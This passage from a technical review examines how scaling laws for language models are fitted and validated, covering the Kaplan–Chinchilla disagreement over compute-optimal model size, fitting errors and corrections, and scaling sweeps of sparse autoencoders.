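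Everett and Qiu chose the coupled law with a shared exponent, which had the lowest AICc and BIC among formulas with the same number of parameters and predicted held-out long training runs about as well as the best alternative. They say this doesn't show that the formula is the only correct one, and the ranking of the candidates was not consistent across their bootstrap samples. They also note that leaving out single losses is a weaker test than leaving out a whole group, because the fit still includes neighbouring lengths and other optimizers.

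### What larger sets of runs show about the shape

Dozens or hundreds of runs can test curve shapes that five runs cannot, and most of the recent evidence counts against the standard two-variable law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, from January 2026, reanalyzed the 245 Chinchilla runs, excluding the five with the highest losses. It repeatedly fitted a random 80 percent of the rest and predicted the other 20 percent. A small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts from nearby runs, each had almost half the squared error of the standard law.

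This is good evidence that the law has the wrong shape somewhere within the grid. Its typical error was about 0.02, several times the seed standard deviation of a well-tuned modern model. Some of that error may come from reading the losses off a published plot, but this would affect all the methods. Random splits only test interpolation, and nothing in the design of a neural network or a kernel regression ensures that it extrapolates sensibly. The study recommends them for finding the best model size within the grid, where the result hardly changed. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.48 with the network and 0.51 with the standard law.

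The same study defends power laws in general by comparing them with an exponential decay towards a floor. For loss against data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. That rules out the exponential but few other curve shapes, since an exponential levels off abruptly and is easy to outperform over several orders of magnitude.

Videau and colleagues tested the standard law more directly in August 2026. If model size and data act independently, the benefit of extra data cannot depend on model size, so the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to N and D must be zero everywhere. They estimated this derivative from small neighbourhoods of runs, without assuming a scaling law, and found it was non-zero across the whole Farseer grid. It was mostly negative, which means larger models gain more from extra data. The fitted q was between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main grids, and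 the average error for held-out larger models fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent on Farseer. A Farseer law with nine parameters did worse than the coupled law in most tests, so extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

The coupling was weaker on the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of models trained on code, where q was between 0.77 and 0.90 and the two laws were about equally accurate. Among runs close to the best ratio of tokens to parameters, an ordinary power law with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, had a slightly lower average error than the coupled law (0.77 against 0.88 percent). A researcher who will keep to one such ratio may not need a two-variable law.

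Everett and Qiu independently support an interaction between size and data. On their runs, the standard law's typical error was 14.3 thousandths, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 thousandths for the five better formulas, and its residuals formed a clear U shape. But the additive laws in the table fit as well as the coupled ones, so the runs establish the interaction but not its formula.

One of the two rejected formulas also included an interaction. It is algebraically the same as the additive law with separate exponents, except that it restricts the sign of one exponent so that the data term must shrink as the model grows. This restriction raised the error from 3.1 to 14.9, so a limit set in the fitting code can matter as much as the choice of formula.

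Broken power laws are the most flexible of the candidates. Caballero and other researchers introduced them in 2022, and each additional break adds three parameters. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend them to several variables at once, with extra terms for overfitting and for settings, such as the learning rate, that hurt performance when too large. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than other formulas gave. Someone with a handful of runs can hardly use these formulas. A curve with one break and a floor already has six parameters, so AICc is undefined below nine runs. The runs also give no information about a break beyond the largest run. And the user has to choose how many breaks to allow and which variables can limit performance, so the general formula is a large family of candidates.

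### How other choices move the result

The formula is only one of the choices an analyst makes. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs: the Chinchilla runs, a 2024 set of models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion. They changed one decision at a time and compared the resulting recommendations for model size and amount of data.

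The choice of runs strongly affected the result. For budgets above 10^22 operations, the recommended number of tokens per parameter was below 18 when the fit used only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when it used only runs with at least 22. The recommendation therefore partly reflected the range of ratios in the data. Removing all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the result substantially, as did using one learning rate for all sizes instead of tuning it for each.

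Including checkpoints saved during training sometimes made the fits more stable. The fits also depended on the search's starting values. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that started from the published coefficients ended almost exactly where it began, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a fit with a smaller error. An analyst who starts from a famous result can therefore appear to confirm it. On the researchers' own runs, the full search gave the law furthest from the published one.

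Li and colleagues tried fitting with the Huber loss on log residuals, the plain Huber loss, squared error and absolute error. The results differed less than for most other choices, though the recommended model sizes still covered a wide range. Replacing a detailed operation count with 6ND had no visible effect.

These comparisons show how much the fit depends on such choices, but not which choice is best. Li and colleagues often describe a fit by how close it comes to the published Chinchilla law, but a close match doesn't make the fit accurate. Readers often cannot check these choices, since only 28 of the 51 papers in the survey describe how they fitted the curve and only 19 share analysis code. Most of the surveyed papers report no meaningful validation of the law.

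### Reporting one formula after trying several

Suppose a researcher tries four formulas, keeps the one that fits best and reports its 95 percent interval. The interval is too narrow because it leaves out the disagreement between formulas that fit about equally well. It also estimates the noise from the residuals of the chosen formula, which was chosen partly because those residuals happened to be small. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explicitly labels its forecast band as dependent on the assumed power law and floor, but many published bands have no such label.

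Fixing the formula before seeing the results removes the second problem. The researcher can also decide in advance on the starting values, the rule for excluding runs and the test that would lead them to abandon the formula. The Delphi team's advance forecast, described earlier, took a similar approach. But a formula fixed in advance can still be wrong, and an interval around it is then as misleading as if the researcher had chosen the formula after seeing the results.

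Averaging over formulas deals with the first problem. Each formula gets a weight proportional to e^(-Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its AIC exceeds the lowest one. The variance of the averaged forecast is

Σ w (v + (f − f̄)²)

where w is a formula's weight, v the variance of its own forecast f, and f̄ the weighted average. The second term in the brackets is the disagreement that a single-formula interval omits.

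In the four-run example with σ = 0.02, the pure power law and the law with a floor get weights of 0.48 and 0.52. Their forecasts at x = 1,000 are 1.41 ± 0.04 and 1.89 ± 0.21 (± standard error), and the weighted average is 1.66 ± 0.29. Reporting only the pure power law would understate the standard error by a factor of about seven.

An average of 1.66 isn't a very useful forecast, since neither formula predicts it. Reporting both forecasts and saying that the runs cannot distinguish between them would be more informative. Averaging also covers only the formulas on the list, with weights that come from the same few runs. The network that Lee and colleagues trained on synthetic curves averages over a very large family of shapes, but the weight of each shape then depends on the network's prior. For text, a researcher can reasonably rule out the pure power law before looking at the data, because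 it predicts a loss that approaches zero, which is impossible. This narrows the range more than any criterion could with four noisy runs.

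## Why did published fits disagree about how large a model to train?

The best-documented dispute over scaling-law fits concerns how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data at the same rate. Neither recommendation is current advice anymore, but later researchers worked out in detail why the two differed, and most of the causes had little to do with random noise.

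### From a fitted law to a model size

As the first section explained, the two-variable law has its lowest loss at a fixed budget where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

best N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The power β/(α+β) is the allocation exponent. If the budget grows 100-fold, an exponent of 0.5 means using 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens, while an exponent of 0.73 means using 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the tokens. This exponent and the constant G together determine the number of tokens per parameter at a given budget.

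### What the two studies advised

Kaplan and colleagues reported an allocation exponent of 0.73, from models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. They noticed that their laws contradicted each other at large scale, because the loss predicted from compute eventually fell below the minimum predicted from the amount of data. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, which they considered many orders of magnitude away. Training Chinchilla two years later took 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range.

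Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways:

- For the envelope method (their Approach 1), they trained each model size for four different lengths. At each level of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss so far, then fitted a power law to the sizes of those models.
- For the parabola method (Approach 2), they chose nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of various sizes at each. This gives one IsoFLOP curve per budget. They fitted a parabola to each curve against the logarithm of model size, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.
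- For the surface fit (Approach 3), they fitted the two-variable law to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the split from its coefficients.

| Method | Allocation exponent | Published 80 percent interval | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 1.5 trillion |
| Parabola | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 1.7 trillion |
| Surface fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 4.1 trillion |

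The surface fit recommends well over twice as much data as the other two methods, and its interval is about one-seventieth as wide as the parabola method's. A numerical fault turned out to be the main cause of its preference for smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues had plausibly attributed this preference to a slight curvature in the data, combined with the low weight that the Huber loss gave to low-compute runs.

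"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, including 67.6 against 60.0 percent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In a smaller test at 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model also beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that the older law recommended. These results are good evidence for training smaller models on more tokens, but they don't show whether 40 or 70 billion parameters would have been best at Chinchilla's budget, a choice on which the paper's three methods disagreed.

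### Small models trained at a disadvantage

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long learning-rate schedule for every run, so the rate had hardly started to fall when the shorter runs reached their best point.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 setup with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 runs in all. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, one of the two text collections they used.

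| Setup | Allocation exponent | 95 percent interval | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Compute of the final layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Optimizer settings tuned instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.997 |

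The 2020 study's published exponent, 0.73, includes an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens processed per training step. The reproduction should be compared with the exponent before that adjustment, 0.88.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, so the original explanation accounts for little of the gap. Three other problems mattered much more. The 2020 study did not count the compute used by the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. This understated the size of the largest models by about 10 percent and of the smallest by about 90 percent. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained. The batches were also so large that small models at their best size trained for only a few hundred steps.

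All three problems are worse for small models, so they tilt the fitted line. The budgets in this experiment span a factor of 2,048. Suppose the estimated best size is half the true one at the lowest budget, correct at the highest, and wrong by a steadily shrinking factor in between. The points still lie on a straight line on log axes, but its slope, the allocation exponent, is 0.09 too high.

An error bar cannot reveal such a problem, just as it cannot reveal the uneven tuning described earlier. R-squared was above 0.99 at every stage, yet the gap between the first and last intervals in the table is more than ten times the width of the wider of the two.

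Even a forecast of the loss might have looked accurate. Porian and colleagues found that poor training raised the loss of small models, but that leaving some compute out of the count lowered the curve of best loss against compute by about as much. The original and corrected setups therefore gave nearly the same curve, although they led to very different recommended model sizes.

The corrected setup may itself favour runs near 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because the researchers tuned the optimizer for runs at that ratio. They checked their tuning data and concluded that the effect was probably small. The tuned settings gave a similar exponent of 0.518 on the other text collection.

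### The same runs with two exponents

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a Chinchilla-family model with about 10 million other parameters.

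If M is the number of non-embedding parameters, the total N is roughly M + 47,491 M^(1/3). The cube-root term dominates in very small models, so the size penalty A/N^α falls as M^(-α/3) instead of M^(-α). The allocation exponent then becomes β/(α/3 + β), which is about 0.76 with the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted to the Chinchilla runs. In very large models it returns to 0.51. Excluding embedding parameters therefore makes the plot of optimal model size against compute curve on log-log axes, and a straight line fitted to the small models is too steep for the large ones.

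Pearce and Song then simulated loss curves from the Chinchilla law for the range of sizes in the 2020 study. Ignoring embeddings gave an allocation exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published coefficients they used. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both exponents come from the same runs, so seed variance cannot explain any of the difference.

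The two accounts differ somewhat on how much each cause mattered. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted value of 0.73 and did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88, and how much of the discrepancy a correction seems to explain can depend on which corrections came before it. Both found that how size and compute were counted mattered a great deal and that learning-rate decay mattered little.

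Some of the disagreement between studies may reflect real differences between datasets. The Chinchilla team found exponents of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported 0.450 and 0.524 for two versions of its own data and 0.578 for OpenWebText2. But Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's higher figure comes from repeating the text, so an apparent difference between datasets can come from the training setup.

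### A surface fit that stopped early

The odd result from the surface fit was still unexplained. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. The original losses were never released, so they extracted 245 runs from the points in one figure of the original paper's PDF. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five runs that used very little data for their model size and had losses up to 70 percent above those of comparable runs, then refitted the law to the other 240.

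| Parameter | Original fit, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The standard error of B is 62 percent of its value, but the runs constrain the data penalty B/D^β much better than they constrain B alone. B is the penalty for a model trained on a single token, so estimating it requires extrapolating far below the billions of tokens used in the runs. At 30 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 cuts the penalty by about 38 percent, and B has to rise by 62 percent to compensate. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B jumped to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, while the allocation exponent stayed at 0.51.

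"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found a standard error of 0.018 for the allocation exponent, which implies an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide. The interval published in the original Chinchilla study, 0.454 to 0.455, is about 50 times narrower. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the replication estimated that this precision would take roughly 600,000 runs, while the original study had fewer than 500.

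Part of the gap comes from the resampling method. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of 80 percent of the runs. If no subset contained repeats, this would roughly halve the spread, for the same reason as with the 90 percent subsets described earlier. Having more than 400 runs instead of 240 would narrow the interval a little further. Even after accounting for both effects, the interval is almost 20 times too narrow.

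The rest came from the optimizer, the program that searches for the best parameters. It stops when further steps seem to improve the fit too little. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This doesn't change which parameters are best, but with 400 runs it makes every improvement in the loss 400 times smaller. The Huber loss was already tiny, at about 0.0000045 for a run whose prediction is off by half a percent, so the search stopped before it reached the best fit. This also happened in each resampled fit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the interval was extremely narrow. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

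Rounding caused a separate error. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the data penalty by 13 percent, or about 0.04 nats. That is roughly 15 times the seed standard deviation in the OpenEuroLLM runs. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit between the published law and the recovered points, although the unrounded law still fitted significantly worse than the refit.

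Besiroglu and colleagues put the original law's recommendation at about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for their refit. The exact ratio depends on the budget and the rounding. At Chinchilla's budget, the formula for the best N gives:

| Coefficients | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 41 billion | 59 |
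| Refit | 73 billion | 18 |

The refit agrees with the envelope and parabola methods, and with the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Readers could have spotted a problem in 2022 just by comparing the three methods' token counts.

By 2024, other researchers had used the faulty coefficients to weigh training costs against running costs, to estimate carbon emissions and to choose the size of a small open model. Besiroglu and colleagues list these studies in a summary on the website of their research group, Epoch AI. Some of Epoch's own work had also relied on the coefficients. The recovered points have since become a standard dataset, and *Practical Scaling Laws* still treated them as the reference set for this formula in 2026.

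### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Many researchers avoid the surface fit and use the parabola method, which needs no difficult search. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives biased answers even when the losses contain no noise and the two-variable law is exactly right.

The reason is that an IsoFLOP curve is usually lopsided. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for that budget. Expanding the two-variable law around w = 0 gives

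L ≈ lowest loss + K (w² + (β − α)w³/3)

where K is a positive constant. If α and β differ, the cubic term makes the curve steeper on one side. A parabola has no cubic term, so the fit imitates it by shifting the minimum sideways. With 15 evenly spaced sizes per curve, the shift in the logarithm of the best size is about (α − β)h²/9, where h is the logarithm of the largest size divided by the best one.

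For the published Chinchilla exponents, Czech and colleagues report an intercept error of 0.3 percent when model sizes range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1 percent when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. The intercept is the logarithm of the power law's constant, and a 4.1 percent error in it corresponds to recommending 5.1 percent too few tokens. The token shortfall is the same percentage at every compute budget, so the allocation exponent stays correct. Adding runs within the same range of sizes would not remove the error.

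These errors are small compared with the others in this dispute. They grow when α and β are far apart, as they are for some models trained on several kinds of data. With α three times β, the wide grid gives a token count that is 23 percent too low.

Off-centre sampling can cause larger errors. Researchers choose the model sizes before they know which is best, so the range may not be centred on the minimum. If it is off by the same factor at every budget, the allocation exponent is still correct and only the constant is wrong. If the range is centred at the lowest budget but drifts away from the minimum as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in the published IsoFLOP curves from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. When they combined drift with very unequal exponents in noise-free simulations, the recommended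 number of tokens was off by up to 35 percent.

### The cost for Llama 3

To estimate how much compute these errors could waste, Czech and colleagues read the losses for Meta's Llama 3 off a published figure. Their parabola fit reproduced the exponent in the Llama 3 paper. They then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, where the parabola method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than surface fits to the same runs. If the surface fit is right, a better split between model size and tokens would reach the same loss as the parabola method's recommendation with 6.5 percent less compute.

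They estimate that the waste cost $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming that H100 chips run at half their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. With the chip's usual peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, the same assumptions give about $2.8 million. The $1.4 million estimate is probably based on the doubled peak that Nvidia quotes for sparse calculations.

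The 6.5 percent figure depends on the surface fit being correct, and the two-variable law has the problems described in the previous section. The figure also includes more than the parabola's bias. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 runs from their fitted surface, with a narrow grid that drifted off centre, the waste was only 0.2 percent, so most of the difference came from particular features of the real runs.

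The researchers discarded points too far to one side of a curve's minimum, and all runs at budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum. The two methods then gave nearly identical recommendations for Llama 3. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the same procedure cut the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. In both cases, the methods agreed more closely with fewer runs because the discarded ones were badly placed or uninformative.

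### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the surface directly, with a method that makes the search much easier. Once α and β are fixed, the two-variable law is linear in E, A and B:

L = E × 1 + A × N^(-α) + B × D^(-β)

Ordinary linear regression then finds the best E, A and B exactly, without a search. Variable projection uses this as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for α and β, for example 32 of each.
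2. At each of the 1,024 pairs, solve for E, A and B by linear regression and record the squared error.
3. Start a local search over α and β from the best pair, solving for the other three parameters again at every step.

The computer now searches two dimensions instead of five. The same 1,024 starting points spread over five dimensions would allow only four values per parameter. The search is also far less likely to stop before it reaches the best fit, because the curvature of the fitting error varies much less between directions. In one of their examples, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature fell from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11.

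They compared the methods on noisy simulated runs with a lopsided surface and a drifting grid. The largest error in the allocation exponent was 716 percent for the parabola method, 44 percent for the surface fit as Hoffmann and colleagues had specified it, and 34 percent for variable projection. The 716 percent error is the worst of 9,216 fits, some with only two budgets and four runs per budget, so it doesn't indicate the typical error. With an ideal grid and a symmetric surface, the parabola method is unbiased, but its estimates still had about eight times the variance, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision.

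Variable projection finds the best fit more reliably, but it doesn't narrow the set of near-optimal fits. As a check on their code, Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs by squared error and got an allocation exponent of 0.567, three standard errors above the 0.513 from Besiroglu and colleagues. At Chinchilla's budget, their coefficients imply a 126-billion-parameter model with only 6 tokens per parameter. Another program gave the same coefficients, so the optimizer didn't cause the difference. Czech and colleagues used a different error measure and only runs below 10^21 operations, and they may have kept the five outliers.

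### Large disagreements at almost equal loss

Loss differs little across the recommended model sizes, which range from 41 to 126 billion parameters. The table compares them at Chinchilla's compute budget, assuming the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is correct. The first row extrapolates the 2020 law, counting only half the compute to allow for batch size. This adjustment reproduces the model size that Hoffmann and colleagues derived from the law for their test that used less compute.

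| Source of the recommendation | Model size | Loss above the minimum | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 490 billion | 0.038 | 71% |
| Original surface fit, unrounded | 41 billion | 0.003 | 11% |
| Czech and colleagues, code check | 126 billion | 0.003 | 10% |

An excess loss of 0.003 is about one seed standard deviation in the OpenEuroLLM runs. IsoFLOP curves are so flat near the minimum that a threefold range of model sizes gives almost the same loss, so small errors in the losses or the formula can move the estimated best size a long way. The 2020 advice was wrong by enough to matter a great deal. The later disputes involve roughly a tenth of the compute, which is still a lot of money for the largest models. Developers of small and medium-sized models now often deliberately train well past the compute-optimal amount of data, so they have less use for the exact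 ratio.

### Which errors would more runs have cured?

| Source of error | Would more runs of the same kind help? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the losses | yes, with the square root of their number | a correctly computed interval |
| Uncounted parameters and compute | no | recounting the same runs |
| Long warmup and untuned small models | no | retraining with settings chosen for each size |
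| Early stopping of the fit | no | restarting the search or rescaling the error |
| Rounded coefficients | no | plotting residuals from the printed formula |
| Lopsided IsoFLOP curves | no | fitting the surface as well |
| Off-centre model sizes | only if the new runs are on the other side of the minimum | plotting each IsoFLOP curve |
| Wrong formula | only if they cover new combinations of N and D | errors on held-out larger runs |

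Random noise leaves the fit very uncertain even with 240 runs. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. More runs would narrow that range, especially expensive ones, since the recovered runs stop at 318 billion tokens.

The placement of the runs matters more than their number when the formula is wrong. When Videau and colleagues fitted the laws to only the low-compute edges of the Farseer grid, the standard law's average error on larger held-out models rose from 1.5 to 4.3 percent, and their coupled law's error rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

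Finding most of the remaining errors takes little compute. Recounting parameters, restarting a search and fitting the same runs by a second method require no new training. Retraining small models with better settings takes some compute, but Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar settings with 1.4 × 10^19 operations, about a tenth of the compute used in one of their constant-learning-rate scaling experiments.

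## What can sparse-autoencoder sweeps establish?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to study how language models work, because many latents match recognisable concepts. They also fit scaling laws to SAEs, where the problems from the earlier sections are more severe. A sweep can contain hundreds of SAEs and still cover only two or three widths.

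### What a sweep varies and measures

A sweep trains one SAE per run on the same activations, varying the width n (the number of latents), the sparsity k (the number active at once) and the training length. In the TopK design, the encoder gives every latent a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the k corresponding dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its score. The usual loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement over guessing the average.

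Wider SAEs learn more slowly, so a sweep needs a rule for how long to train each one. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tried two rules. The first aims for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of compute, as for language models. They call this arguably unprincipled for SAEs, because SAEs are trained for their latents, and a wider dictionary makes the loss easier to lower whether or not its latents are better. The second rule trains every SAE until its loss stops improving. On GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens this takes grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token grows roughly with n, so an SAE four times as wide takes about ten times as much compute to train fully.

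### Six coefficients from one layer of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted this law to their losses after full training:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At any fixed k, this is a power law in width plus a floor. The exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. The floor is the second exponential, which falls slowly as k rises. Later studies still use this 2024 formula, although the model is long out of date.

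Gao and colleagues give no error bars for the law's coefficients and don't state how many SAEs they fitted it to, so a reader cannot work out its degrees of freedom. They lacked the compute to train their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, to convergence, so it is not part of the series of fully trained SAEs.

The law holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activations. As k approaches that number, reconstruction becomes trivial. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends bent noticeably at k = 512, where many latents were active much of the time.

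The fitted floor is also uncertain, because it may be a slowly falling term and not a true limit. Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, since an SAE of unlimited width could in principle rebuild every activation exactly. They added one because it made the fit substantially better, and they tentatively attribute it to unstructured noise in the activations. When they trained SAEs on pure random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 activations. A component with an exponent of 0.04 shrinks by only about a quarter when the width grows a thousandfold, so it would look much like a constant over any range of widths that researchers could afford to train.

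### What two widths show

Suppose the GPT-4 law is exactly right, and a researcher trains SAEs at only two widths, 16,384 and 65,536. Two points cannot determine a floor, so the researcher fits a power law without one. The values in the table are the law's own predictions, with no noise.

| k | True exponent | Floor | Loss at 16,384 | Loss at 65,536 | Exponent fitted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
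| 16 | 0.133 | 0.211 | 0.553 | 0.495 | 0.080 |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 0.445 | 0.094 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.108 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.428 | 0.362 | 0.121 |

At k = 32, the fit gives an exponent of 0.094, but the true exponent is 0.163. The estimate is low because width lowers only the reducible loss, which is about 58 percent of the total loss at these widths, and 58 percent of 0.163 is about 0.094.

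A third width in the middle would hardly help. At 32,768 latents, the law predicts a loss of 0.4745, and the no-floor curve through the other two points predicts 0.4752. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that 0.16 percent difference. The error would be clear only in much wider SAEs, since the no-floor curve is too low by about 4 percent at 1 million latents and about 12 percent at 16 million.

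*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fitted power laws without a floor to SAEs trained on embeddings (numerical summaries) of scientific abstracts. The SAEs had between about 3,000 and 14,000 latents, a 4.5-fold range. The exponents ran from 0.12 to 0.18 and rose with k, and the R-squared values were above 0.93. As in the table above, these exponents may be well below the ones that govern the reducible loss. They describe the average slope over this range of widths, and the slope could be quite different outside it.

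### 844 SAEs and mostly two widths

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It examines whether SAE scaling changes from layer to layer within a model, and whether the shape of the activations explains the change. It uses all 844 SAEs for the main activations in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of these, 312 cover the 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and 532 cover the 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model.

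That averages about 12 SAEs per layer, but most of them differ only in sparsity. Just two widths are available at every layer, 16,000 and 65,000 in the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a four-parameter law without a floor at each layer:

ln L = a₀ + b ln n + c ln k + d ln n ln k

Testing several sparsities provides some check on how the loss depends on k, but none on the shape of the curve in n. At a fixed k, the exponent is in effect the slope between two points, and it agreed to within 0.01 with a slope calculated directly from the two losses.

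Only six layers, three in each model, have enough widths to identify a floor. For these layers, Zaher and colleagues fitted the full six-parameter law to as many as seven widths. They first removed combinations of width and sparsity that conflicted with the formula, for example because the loss rose with width. They kept 193 of 212 combinations, and most of the 19 they removed were at the two largest widths. Removing badly trained SAEs is reasonable, but it also discards evidence that could count against the formula.

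### What predicts the exponent?

Zaher and colleagues then described the activations at each layer with four numbers. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which nearby activations vary. Curvature measures how far the activations bend away from a flat patch. The other two measure how quickly that patch turns from one point to the next and how much the local dimension varies.

Curvature was the best single predictor of the no-floor exponent at k = 50. In a simple regression across layers, it accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the smaller model and 93 percent in the larger. A regression fitted to either model also predicted the other well, with an R-squared of 0.92 or 0.97 depending on the direction.

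These percentages overstate the evidence, because neighbouring layers are very similar. The correlation between one layer's exponent and the next layer's was 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.99 in the larger, so 42 layers contain much less information than 42 independent measurements. Almost any quantity that changes smoothly with depth would correlate with another. A flexible function of depth, with no geometric variables, accounted for 99 percent of the variance in both models.

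Zaher and colleagues left out about a quarter of the layers at a time, as a continuous block, along with one layer on each side. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the missing exponents with an R-squared of 0.83 and 0.96. The best formula based on depth scored −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average. They also shifted the exponents along the layers relative to the geometry, and the true alignment was better than every shifted one. The p-values were 0.038 and 0.024, the smallest attainable with so few possible shifts.

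The block test is good evidence that geometry carries useful information about a layer's exponent. It is somewhat weaker evidence that geometry predicts the exponent better than depth does, because polynomials extrapolate badly and the geometric model uses measurements from the held-out layers. Geometry did not predict the residuals from the flexible depth curve, but only about 1 percent of the variance remained, so that test had little chance of finding anything.

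Noise in the exponents probably does not seriously undermine the correlation. Zaher and colleagues estimated this noise at 0.003 to 0.0045 by measuring the losses on a different text collection. Their estimate leaves out seed variance, because both measurements use the same SAEs. If each loss varied by 1 percent between seeds, the exponent in the smaller model would have a standard deviation of about 0.010. That is larger than their estimate but still small compared with the exponents' range of 0.12 to 0.23 across that model's three layers with many SAE widths.

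### Curvature may act through the floor
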